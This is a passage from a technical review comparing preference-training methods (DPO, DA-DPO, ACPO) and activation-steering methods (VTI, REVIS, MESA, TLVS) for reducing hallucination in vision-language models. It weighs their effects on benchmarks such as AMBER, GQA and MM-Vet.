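|---|---|---|---|---|
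| Unmodified | 34.7% | 51.6% | 64.4 | 58.8 |
| RLAIF-V | 16.2% | 50.4% | 62.8 | 57.9 |
| OPA-DPO | 11.4% | 45.5% | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Yu, Xu and colleagues' method | 13.6% | 48.6% | 65.5 | 59.4 |

RLAIF-V more than halved the hallucination rate and lost only 1.2 points of coverage, but it also lost 1.5 points on MMBench in English. OPA-DPO lost 6.1 points of coverage, yet its English MMBench score rose. Losses in coverage and in question answering apparently don't have to occur together. These MMBench changes are small, but they were much larger for LLaVA-RLHF, which scored 51.4 in English and 39.5 in Chinese, though that model may differ from the others in more than its preference training.

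Coverage varies partly because answers differ in length, which researchers can adjust deliberately. Yu, Xu and colleagues used their first round of training mainly to lengthen the answers while keeping the same style, by adding an ordinary fine-tuning term on the reference answers with a weight of 0.2. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell only from 55.0% to 48.7% in that round, and most of the improvement came in the second, on-policy round. In one of their examples, a second round on reference answers made the model repeat itself.

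Answer length affects both CHAIR and AMBER's hallucination rate. When Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-13B with plain DPO, coverage on AMBER rose from 52.4% to 61.9% and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 7.1% to 6.6%. But the hallucination rate, which is the share of answers with at least one hallucination, rose from 33.9% to 45.7%, probably because the trained model named more objects per answer.

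### Learning too much from easy pairs

Qiu and colleagues found much larger losses than those on MMBench. Their preference data, from a project called BPO, contains 180,000 pairs. The rejected answers come either from prompting a model with a weakened image or from a language model that inserts errors. They measured general ability with GQA, whose questions about real photographs often need several steps of reasoning, and SEED-Bench, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions.

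| Model and training | AMBER, answers with a hallucination | AMBER coverage | GQA | SEED-Bench | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unmodified | 36.4% | 51.0% | 62.0% | 66.1% | 63.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 45.3% | 57.8% | 70.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 64.8% | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, unmodified | 33.9% | 52.4% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DPO | 45.7% | 61.9% | 60.9% | 53.5% | 74.1 |
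| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DA-DPO | 32.2% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 61.4% | 74.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, unmodified | 70.4% | 74.8% | 59.6% | 75.8% | 80.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DPO | 59.0% | 66.5% | 55.0% | 73.7% | 72.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DA-DPO | 51.8% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 75.6% | 73.7 |

With plain DPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B lost almost 17 points on GQA while gaining nearly 7 on LLaVA-Bench. A model can therefore improve on LLaVA-Bench while getting much worse on another benchmark, which weakens the main evidence that HSA-DPO has no alignment tax.

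It is less clear that the models became worse at seeing or reasoning. The 7B model's score fell most on GQA and the 13B model's on SEED-Bench, although both models were trained on the same dataset. The answer format may be one reason for the drops. GQA answers are a word or short phrase, and SEED-Bench is multiple choice, so a model that has learned to write full sentences could lose marks for correct answers.

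Qiu and colleagues blame the mix of pairs. In an easy pair, the rejected answer is plainly wrong, while in a hard pair the two answers differ only in a detail. They set aside a tenth of the pairs, sorted these by difficulty, and tracked the model's rewards on them during training. The reward grew fastest on the easiest pairs, and they conclude that the model overfits to them. They use the term loosely, because overfitting usually means that a model improves on its training data but gets worse on new data, and here the model kept improving on easy pairs it had not seen.

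Their remedy, difficulty-aware DPO (DA-DPO), estimates the difficulty of each pair and changes β accordingly:

1. CLIP measures how well each answer matches the image, and the method takes the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer.
2. LLaVA-1.5 gives the log-probability of each answer, and the method again takes the difference.
3. A normal distribution converts each difference into a number between 0 and 1 according to where the pair stands in the dataset. A number near 1 means an easy pair.
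4. The method averages the two numbers, giving more weight to the model that more often prefers the chosen answer, and adds 1.

The result, b, lies between 1 and 2 and multiplies β in the DPO loss:

L = −log σ(b × β × [R(y₊) − R(y₋)])

The larger β keeps the model closer to the reference on the easy pairs. Its effect on the push from each pair changes during training. With β = 0.2, the easiest pair starts with a push of 0.20 and the hardest with 0.10. The two are equal when the gap between the log-ratios reaches about 4.4. At a gap of 10, the push is 0.007 for the easy pair and 0.024 for the hard one. Under DA-DPO, the model therefore learns the easy pairs quickly, after which they have little effect on training.

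It recovered most of what LLaVA-1.5-7B had lost on GQA and SEED-Bench, and it reduced hallucination further. The 13B model still scored 6 points below its starting point on SEED-Bench. The plain DPO figures for the 7B model come from weights that BPO's developers released, so other training settings may differ too.

If easy pairs caused the damage, removing them should also help. Qiu and colleagues tested this by dropping the easiest half of the pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA accuracy rose from 45.3% to 56.3%, but its SEED-Bench score fell further, from 57.7% to 52.2%. They also trained on one quarter of the data at a time, and the results depended on which model ranked the pairs. When CLIP ranked them, training on the hardest quarter lowered the Object HalBench rate to 41.3%, compared with 52.7% for the easiest. When LLaVA ranked them, the rates for the two quarters were almost equal, at 46.7%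 and 46.3%.

DA-DPO also raises β for nearly every pair, by about half on average, which holds the whole model closer to its starting point. That alone could preserve some general ability, and running plain DPO with β = 0.3 would show how much. The higher β is probably not the whole explanation, because the choice of scoring models affects general ability while leaving the average β about the same. When the researchers replaced CLIP with the larger EVA-CLIP, the SEED-Bench score was 56.2%, slightly worse than with plain DPO. Also replacing LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-OneVision raised it to 65.5%.

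The preference data seems to matter at least as much as the remedy. Plain DPO on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's GQA accuracy by only 2.2 points and its SEED-Bench accuracy by 2.6. With 10,000 human-labelled pairs from LLaVA-RLHF, the losses were 1.3 and 1.6 points. These datasets are much smaller than BPO and contain different kinds of errors, so the amount of training or the type of pair could explain the smaller losses.

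### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss itself may also cause harm, because it can fall even when the chosen answers end up with a lower average log-probability than before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

Experiments on text-only models, some with only a single prompt and one-word answers, showed that preference training can make the preferred answer less likely. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs. Some of the lost probability went to "Yes".

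An example with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. Let the output vectors be (−2, 1) for "No", (−2, −1) for "Never" and (2, 2) for "Yes", and let the hidden state start at (−1, 0). "No" and "Never" each have a probability of about 50%, and "Yes" has 1%. To make "No" more likely relative to "Never", training moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, which is (0, 2) because the −2 they share cancels out. At (−1, 2), "No" has risen to 87%. But the second number is larger for "Yes" than for "No", so moving further in this direction favors "Yes". At (−1, 5), "Yes" has 73% and "No" only 27%, although "No" has become even more likely relative to "Never".

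For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the problem:

CHES = (sum of h over the chosen answer) · (sum of h over the rejected answer) − |sum of h over the chosen answer|²

Here h is the decoder's final hidden state before each token. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. In three text-only models, the chosen answers lost more probability when the training pairs had higher scores, and gained probability when the scores were low. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

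Displacement can have serious consequences. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. The researchers also note that DPO often improves general performance, so displacement may be harmless in many cases, such as when probability moves to another wording of the same answer.

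Later papers on text-only models report the same tendency. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO made both answers much less likely, as measured on a test set, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still looks for conditions that would prevent this.

This is a potential problem for fine-grained feedback, which produces nearly identical pairs by design. In the desk example, training might lower the probability of "mouse" and raise that of "keyboard", which could be just as false. Removing similar pairs also conflicts with DA-DPO's advice to give them more weight. But DA-DPO and CHES measure similarity differently, and a pair that differs in one word may still have a low CHES score. Calculating the score for HSA-DPO's or RLHF-V's pairs would show whether they are at risk, and would take little compute.

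### Losses in newer models

In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for displacement by training InternVL3, an open vision-language model with 8 or 14 billion parameters, on 320,000 preference pairs. Under plain DPO, the reward of the chosen answers rose at first, then fell to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. They think this decline causes hallucinations by making the model rely more on the language prior.

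At a reward of +2, however, the chosen answers are still far more probable than they were before training. The reward is β times the log-ratio, so with β = 0.1 the log-ratio is +20. This isn't likelihood displacement as Razin and colleagues define it, although the rise and fall looks like the path of "No" in the small example.

ACPO multiplies the reward of the rejected answer by a factor α that shrinks as training succeeds:

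α = [r(y₊) − 0.1 × (combined length of both answers)] ÷ r(y₋)

L = −log σ(r(y₊) − α × r(y₋))

Here r is the reward, and the method keeps α between 0.3 and 0.95. If the two answers have 120 tokens in total, with a reward of 8 for the chosen one and −10 for the rejected one, α is (8 − 12) ÷ (−10) = 0.4. The push on the rejected answer is then 40% as strong as on the chosen one. With ACPO, the reward of the chosen answers stayed near +10.

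| InternVL3 | POPE | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, unmodified | 88.5 | 69.0% |
| 14B, DPO | 86.9 | 68.6% |
| 14B, ACPO | 89.2 | 70.0% |
| 8B, unmodified | 88.8 | 71.2% |
| 8B, DPO | 86.9 | 68.2% |
| 8B, ACPO | 89.3 | 71.4% |

RealWorldQA tests the understanding of everyday scenes. Plain DPO made both models slightly worse on RealWorldQA and POPE, and ACPO avoided these losses. But DPO did no visible harm on MMBench, where the 14B model scored 83.0% with either DPO or ACPO. It is also unclear whether the falling reward caused the losses on POPE, because under IPO, another variant of DPO, the 8B model's POPE score dropped to 85.6 even though the rewards hardly moved.

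Huang and colleagues' training pairs also included multiple-choice questions, text recognition and formatting instructions. This may be why the 14B model's score on English text recognition rose from 45.6% to 47.9% even with plain DPO. The experiment shows that training on a broad set of preference pairs can preserve or improve general ability, but training only on pairs made to correct hallucinations might not. Other groups cannot easily check the result because the dataset is not public.

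LLaVA-OneVision, trained on the narrower BPO data, shows clearer losses. DA-DPO changed its GQA and SEED-Bench scores by no more than half a point, but its coverage fell by 10.7 points and its LLaVA-Bench score by 6.3, whereas both rose for LLaVA-1.5. Before training, OneVision covered far more objects than LLaVA-1.5 and hallucinated in 70.4% of its answers, so it probably wrote much fuller descriptions. The same preference pairs may have taught LLaVA-1.5 to write more and OneVision to write less.

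## Tests of general ability under steering, and more selective steering

Steering can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to hallucination, even though it doesn't change the weights. The largest measured loss comes from *Revis*, which introduces a steering method called REVIS and uses VTI as a baseline. VTI lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MM-Vet score by almost 14 points. *Revis* also tested VTI on two older models.

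| Model | Captions with a false object | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% → 35% | 70.2 → 56.4 | 2,328 → 2,084 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30% → 29% | 47.0 → 43.4 | 1,804 → 1,685 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54% → 35% | 35.9 → 32.9 | 1,754 → 1,507 |

The captions in this table could run to 512 tokens. With a limit of 64 tokens, VTI did lower the share of Qwen2.5-VL's captions that named a false object, from 14% to 9%. The test used only 100 images, so a change of four or five captions in either direction could be due to chance. On this model, VTI lowered the MM-Vet score by a fifth for an uncertain benefit.

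The loss was uneven across skills. Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score for knowledge fell from 58.6 to 39.9 and its score for writing from 59.0 to 37.8, while spatial awareness fell only from 70.4 to 63.1 and mathematics rose slightly. Steered answers may have been shorter or vaguer, which would hurt most on questions that need a long reply. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score on MME, which consists of yes/no questions, also fell by 10%.

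Other groups found smaller losses on LLaVA-1.5. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that VTI lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 51.5% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and from 43.4% to 42.3% on ViQuAE, which tests knowledge about named people and places. It also reports that ICT, a steering method that builds its directions from noisy images and objects, lowered the model's MM-Vet score from 38.9 to 33.4.

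All these figures come from developers of competing methods. *Revis* doesn't report the steering strengths it used for VTI, although VTI is sensitive to them. Its formula for VTI's text vector also uses a plain average, whereas VTI uses the first principal direction. A small loss on LLaVA-1.5 is fairly well supported, since separate groups found one on different tests, but the 14-point loss on Qwen2.5-VL comes from a single implementation.

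### Removing the language prior from a visual vector

The researchers behind REVIS think that steering does damage because the vectors are entangled, and they tried to show this with a simple visual vector. They ran the model on 100 true captions, with and without the image, and recorded the hidden state at the last token:

v_raw = average of [h(image, true caption) − h(no image, true caption)]

At strengths below 0.4, this vector worked better than VTI on Qwen2.5-VL. Above 0.5 the results quickly got worse, and at about 0.7 the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote nothing. Its CHAIR scores fell to zero, so ranking by CHAIR alone would have put the broken model first.

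The proposed cause is that v_raw also contains the language prior. To capture the prior, the researchers compared two kinds of text that the model processed without an image, hallucinated captions and refusals such as "I don't see any image here":

v_prior = average of [h(no image, hallucinated caption) − h(no image, refusal)]

They report that the two vectors point in similar directions in the deeper layers, so that strengthening the visual signal also strengthens the tendency to guess. REVIS therefore subtracts the part of v_raw that lies along v_prior:

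v_visual = v_raw − [(v_raw·v_prior) ÷ |v_prior|²] × v_prior

For example, let v_raw be (3, 4) and v_prior be (4, 2). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 20, and the squared length of v_prior is also 20, so the formula subtracts v_prior once and leaves (−1, 2). This vector is perpendicular to v_prior, since −1 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 0. At a strength of 0.5, the raw vector would move a hidden state about 2.2 units along the prior, while the purified vector would not move it in that direction.

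Nullu uses a similar projection to remove directions from the weights. REVIS applies its projection only to the steering vector, so any part of the prior already in the hidden state stays there.

The evidence for the shared direction is thin. *Revis* gives no number for the similarity between the two vectors and refers instead to a t-SNE plot, which places similar points close together but doesn't preserve angles. In an appendix, *Revis* also argues that the projection is safe because the two directions are well separated, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are similar.

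Better evidence that the projection helps is that Qwen2.5-VL still worked with the purified vector at a strength of 2.0. The purified vector is shorter than the raw one, so the strengths are not directly comparable. But even if the raw vector and the prior had a cosine similarity of 0.9, the purified vector would keep 44% of the raw vector's length. A strength of 2.0 would then move the hidden state as far as the raw vector does at 0.87, well past the point of collapse. This assumes that both vectors were added at the same layers, which the paper doesn't make clear.

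Output can still collapse after purification. When asked to describe a picture of a girl playing tennis, LLaVA-1.5 steered at a strength of 1.5 produced little more than "image.jpg". The experiment also concerns v_raw rather than VTI's own vectors. VTI's text vector comes from comparing two captions for the same image, and *Revis* doesn't test whether removing the prior from that vector would restore the MM-Vet score.

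### Steering one layer, and only some tokens

REVIS also limits where and when it steers. To choose a layer, the researchers asked the model yes/no questions about 100 COCO images and collected the hidden states from correct and incorrect answers. They gave each state a risk score:

R(h) = −cosine similarity between h and v_visual

REVIS searches backwards from the last layer and chooses the first one where incorrect answers have a higher average risk than correct ones. During generation, it adds α × v_visual to the current token's hidden state at that layer only if the risk exceeds a threshold. For Qwen2.5-VL, the threshold is the 80th percentile of the risk scores from correct answers, so about one in five of the states from those answers would also have triggered steering.

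Without the threshold, LLaVA-1.5 got stuck repeating the word "until" in one description, and its MM-Vet score fell from 33.5 to 28.8. Removing the threshold made almost no difference on Qwen2.5-VL. The choice of layer mattered for both models. Steering Qwen2.5-VL four layers earlier lowered its MM-Vet score to 60.4, and steering LLaVA-1.5 one layer later lowered it to 12.3, far below its score with VTI. The ablations test the strength, the layer and the threshold, but none replaces the projected vector with the raw one, so they don't show how much of REVIS's benefit comes from the projection.

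| Model | Captions with a false object | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% → 25% | 70.2 → 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52% → 46% | 74.3 → 74.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 30% → 26% | 47.0 → 47.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54% → 30% | 35.9 → 33.5 |

REVIS avoided the large loss on Qwen2.5-VL, and the model's score on MMMU-Pro, a difficult multi-subject academic test, rose slightly from 34.8% to 35.7%. The two-point gain on MM-Vet means little because the score ranged from 69.5 to 73.1 as the researchers varied the steering strength. On LLaVA-1.5, REVIS lost 2.4 points, close to VTI's 3.0, although the paper describes the score as stable. The recognition score fell from 41.9 to 36.1, a bigger drop than with VTI, while the spatial awareness score rose from 26.9 to 34.7.

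The POPE results show a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss. On adversarial questions, Qwen2.5-VL recognised 86.4% of the objects that were present, up from 79.9%. But its accuracy implies that it wrongly said yes to 10.8% of absent objects, up from 5.7%. The same calculation gives an increase from 7.5% to 9.8% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 11.8% to 16.2% for LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy rose because the models missed fewer objects that were present, but they hallucinated more on these questions. The purified vector may therefore carry a general tendency to answer yes along with the visual information.

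### Why steered captions get shorter

*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the generated text for side effects of steering. With VTI, the average length of LLaVA-1.5's captions on 1,000 COCO images fell from 98.7 to 80.3, a 19% drop, compared with 8% in the VTI paper's own results.

To find out why, they made the steered and unsteered models process the same fixed text and compared how close each came to stopping. After each token, they computed:

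margin = highest logit of any other token − logit of the token that ends the answer

The margin was consistently lower with VTI, so the steered model was closer to ending its answer. Some of VTI's reduction in false objects may come from stopping sooner. Nullu hardly changed the length of the captions, but rare words appeared more often than in the original model's captions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues blame the way researchers construct the vectors. If a steering direction is the difference between the hidden states for a normal image and a randomly disturbed one, it has two parts:

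d = h(image) − h(disturbed image) = Δ_hallucination + Δ_other

Masking an image or adding random noise makes the model more likely to invent objects, which is the intended effect, but also less certain about everything else, including its wording and when to stop. Adding d then changes all of these together. The equation names the intended and unintended parts but doesn't measure them. The idea is plausible for VTI's visual direction, but it can't explain everything, because VTI's text direction involves no disturbed images and shortened the captions just as much when used alone.

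### MESA: learning the disturbance

MESA, the method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose, replaces the random disturbance with a learned one that should make the model hallucinate while changing little else. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on each training image and on degraded versions of it, with noise, masks, blur, shuffled pieces or no image at all. Record the probabilities for the first token of the answer.
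2. Train a small two-layer network that takes the projected visual features and outputs a disturbance to add to them. The vision-language model itself stays frozen.
3. Subtract the disturbed hidden states from the original ones and find the first principal direction at each layer of the decoder.
4. Add that direction to the hidden states of the generated tokens, in every layer.

Two losses guide the training in step 2. Here P_disturbed is the model's next-token distribution with the learned disturbance, and k runs over the kinds of degradation:

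L_hall = sum over k of wₖ × KL(P_disturbed ‖ P_degraded,k)

L_preserve = KL(P_disturbed ‖ P_original)

L_hall covers the 50 most likely tokens and pulls the distribution towards the model's output on degraded visual input. The weights w are larger for degradations that change the output more. L_preserve leaves out the five most likely tokens and pulls the rest back towards the original distribution. These five hold about 85% of the probability, and the researchers expect hallucinated words to appear among them.

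Suppose the next word in a description of a desk is "cup" with 50% probability, "mouse" with 20% and "beige" with 0.5%. Blurring the image might raise "mouse" to 45% and "beige" to 2%. L_hall rewards the disturbance for reproducing both changes, but L_preserve penalizes the change to "beige". The resulting direction should therefore capture more of the shift toward "mouse" and less of the general effect of blur.

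| Model and steering | Captions with a false object | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unmodified | 48.8% | 77.7% | 98.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VTI | 40.7% | 75.1% | 80.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Nullu | 44.8% | 75.1% | 97.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MESA | 31.0% | 75.8% | 93.5 |
| Qwen-VL, unmodified | 38.7% | 72.7% | 82.4 |
| Qwen-VL, VTI | 31.4% | 72.3% | 70.1 |
| Qwen-VL, Nullu | 34.2% | 71.8% | 81.0 |
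| Qwen-VL, MESA | 29.0% | 72.7% | 83.7 |

With greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely token, MESA shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions by 5% and reduced hallucination more than VTI did. When the model sampled its words instead, MESA shortened the captions by 9% to 10%, and coverage fell by up to 4 points. On AMBER, MESA and VTI had nearly the same hallucination rate (27.4% and 28.1%), but MESA covered 50.4% of the objects, close to the unmodified model's 50.9%, while VTI covered only 47.6%. This supports the claim that MESA is more selective than VTI.

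It is less clear that the two losses work as described. In the ablation table, L_preserve alone lowered the share of captions with a false object to 41.6%, while L_hall alone lowered it only to 46.4%. Captions also became longer with L_hall alone (104.4) and shorter with L_preserve alone (93.8). One would expect the opposite, since L_hall is supposed to supply the hallucination direction and L_preserve to protect the original behaviour. The table's labels may be swapped.

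The training also uses only the first token of each answer, when the model is very unlikely to stop. The losses don't directly protect the point at which the answer ends, so the design doesn't guarantee the better caption length found in MESA's experiments.

The closest thing to a general test of MESA is LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4o graded pairs of answers side by side. MESA scored 5.67 out of 10 for accuracy against VTI's 3.93, and 6.52 against Nullu's 6.10. MESA's score thus changed by almost a point depending on the answer it was paired with, which makes its narrow lead over the unmodified model hard to interpret. The paper has no results on MM-Vet or MME, so it doesn't show whether MESA avoids the losses that *Revis* measured.

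### Choosing a vector by the meaning of the question

REVIS and MESA each use the same direction for every input. Yin and colleagues argue that the direction from false to true answers depends on the subject. They sorted questions from AMBER and SEED-Bench into four clusters by meaning, gave the model each question with a right and a wrong answer, and averaged the differences in the outputs of its attention heads. The differences for the four clusters formed separate groups.

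Dynamic multimodal activation steering stores one truthfulness vector for each cluster. For each question, a separate text model produces an embedding, a vector that represents the question's meaning, and the method picks the cluster whose average embedding is most similar. It then adds that cluster's vector and a fixed visual vector to the attention heads that showed the largest differences. The visual vector is computed by comparing clean images paired with lists of the objects in them to noisy images paired with lists of wrong objects.

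On the hallucination part of MME, choosing among the four vectors worked better than merging them into one. With the merged vector, Qwen-VL did worse on position questions than without steering. The method also raised general scores. LLaVA-1.5 went from 38.9 to 39.3 on MM-Vet, from 52.8% to 62.3% on ScienceQA and from 43.4% to 56.0% on ViQuAE. The last two gains are surprisingly large, because a steering vector can't supply facts that the model never learned. It may help the model use what it knows, or just answer in the expected form.

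Leakage from the benchmark seems to matter little, even though the vectors come partly from AMBER questions. With vectors built from another dataset, LLaVA-1.5's F1 on AMBER fell only from 87.2 to 86.9.

However, the method chooses a vector based only on the question's text. Every image in a CHAIR test comes with the same request for a description, so the method applies the same vector each time, as fixed steering does. It still lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an object not in the image from 51.0% to 30.8%, but selecting a vector for each question can't explain this improvement. The improvement was smaller on newer models, from 47.4% to 43.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% for InternVL3.

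Raising the steering strengths too far or steering too many heads still sharply lowered Qwen-VL's F1 on POPE.

### Steering more where the image matters

In *Steer Where It Matters*, Zhang, Li and colleagues vary the steering strength from token to token. They had LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL process fixed answers with and without the image and compared the probability of each token. Most tokens' probabilities hardly changed, and a small share of tokens accounted for much of the total effect. Averaging over all tokens, as many steering methods do, therefore dilutes the visual signal. If the image matters for only 5% of tokens, averaging shrinks the useful direction to a twentieth of its size and mixes it with noise from the other 95%.

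Token-level visual-sensitivity steering (TLVS) computes its vectors by subtracting the average hidden state of the 5% of tokens that the image affects least from that of the 5% it affects most. It then refines the vectors by training them on RLHF-V's human-corrected answers, with the model's weights frozen. One penalty keeps the model's output close to the original, and another keeps the vectors close to their starting values.

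While the model writes, TLVS computes the next-token distribution twice, with and without the image, and measures the difference:

S = KL(distribution with the image ‖ distribution without it)

strength = 1.5 × σ((S − 0.0913) ÷ 0.293 − 2.25)

0.0913 and 0.293 are the mean and standard deviation of S on a calibration set. If the image makes no difference, S is 0 and the strength is 0.11, so steering is weak but not quite absent. If S is 1, the strength is 1.05. A further rule limits the strength when the model is already confident.

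Zhang, Li and colleagues found that, under this rule, false objects received stronger steering on average than true ones, although the rule might be expected to miss hallucinations because a word that comes from the language prior should depend little on the image. Their finding fits the activation-patching result in which visual evidence contributed to false answers.

Their ablation changes one part of the method at a time. The last row of the table below comes from their main results and shows results for DPO trained on the same human corrections.

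| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER answers with a hallucination | LLaVA-1.5-7B, coverage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AMBER answers with a hallucination | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.4% | 50.3% | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Initial vectors, fixed strength | 35.9% | 45.4% | 26.8% | 50.8% |
| Refined vectors, fixed strength | 28.1% | 44.5% | 20.0% | 48.9% |
| Refined vectors, varying strength | 19.7% | 51.8% | 16.7% | 51.2% |
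| DPO on RLHF-V's corrections | 27.3% | 49.7% | 21.9% | 50.7% |

The strongest evidence that selective steering reduces side effects comes from LLaVA-1.5. With the same refined vectors, varying the steering strength recovered 7 points of coverage and lowered the hallucination rate by another 8 points. Weaker steering overall might have restored the coverage, but it probably would not have reduced hallucination further.

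The human corrections also matter. On LLaVA-1.5, the initial vectors applied at a fixed strength lowered coverage by 5 points and barely reduced hallucination. TLVS is thus partly a training method, though it trains only the vectors.

TLVS also did better than DPO on AMBER for both models, which suggests that human corrections can be at least as useful for training vectors as for training weights. But on HallusionBench, LLaVA-1.5 scored lower with TLVS (46.5%) than with DPO (51.3%). Zhang, Li and colleagues tested TLVS only on hallucination benchmarks, so its effect on general ability is unknown.

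### Selectivity and cost

The methods differ in which parts of the computation they leave alone, and that affects how much time they need.

| Method | What it leaves mostly unchanged | Extra time per token |
|---|---|---|
| VTI | Nothing in the decoder, since it steers every layer | Very little |
| REVIS | Every layer except one, and tokens with a low risk score | None measurable |
| MESA | No layers, but its vectors should affect less than hallucination and wording together | Little |
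| Dynamic steering | Attention heads outside the selected group | Little |
| TLVS | Tokens that the image hardly affects | About twice the original time |

TLVS needs a second pass through the model for every token, which raised the time per token from 31 to 64 milliseconds, while memory use rose by only 1%. A preference-trained model has no such overhead after training, so TLVS lacks one of the usual advantages of steering. REVIS checks its risk score on a hidden state that the model has already computed, and its time per token stayed at 25 milliseconds.

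The developers of each method usually run older methods themselves or copy the published figures. Yin and colleagues give CHAIR scores for VTI identical to those in VTI's own paper. The unmodified LLaVA-1.5 scores 38.9 on MM-Vet in their paper and 35.9 in *Revis*, which used a different language model as the judge. This 3-point gap is as large as the loss *Revis* attributes to VTI on this model.

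Comparisons within one paper avoid this problem but can still favour the new method. Yin and colleagues searched up to 726 combinations of settings, with eleven values for each of two strengths and six numbers of attention heads. Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose MESA's strength by its results on the CHAIR benchmark. A fairer comparison would tune every method equally on separate images, set each to the same hallucination rate, and then measure coverage, answer length and MM-Vet score.
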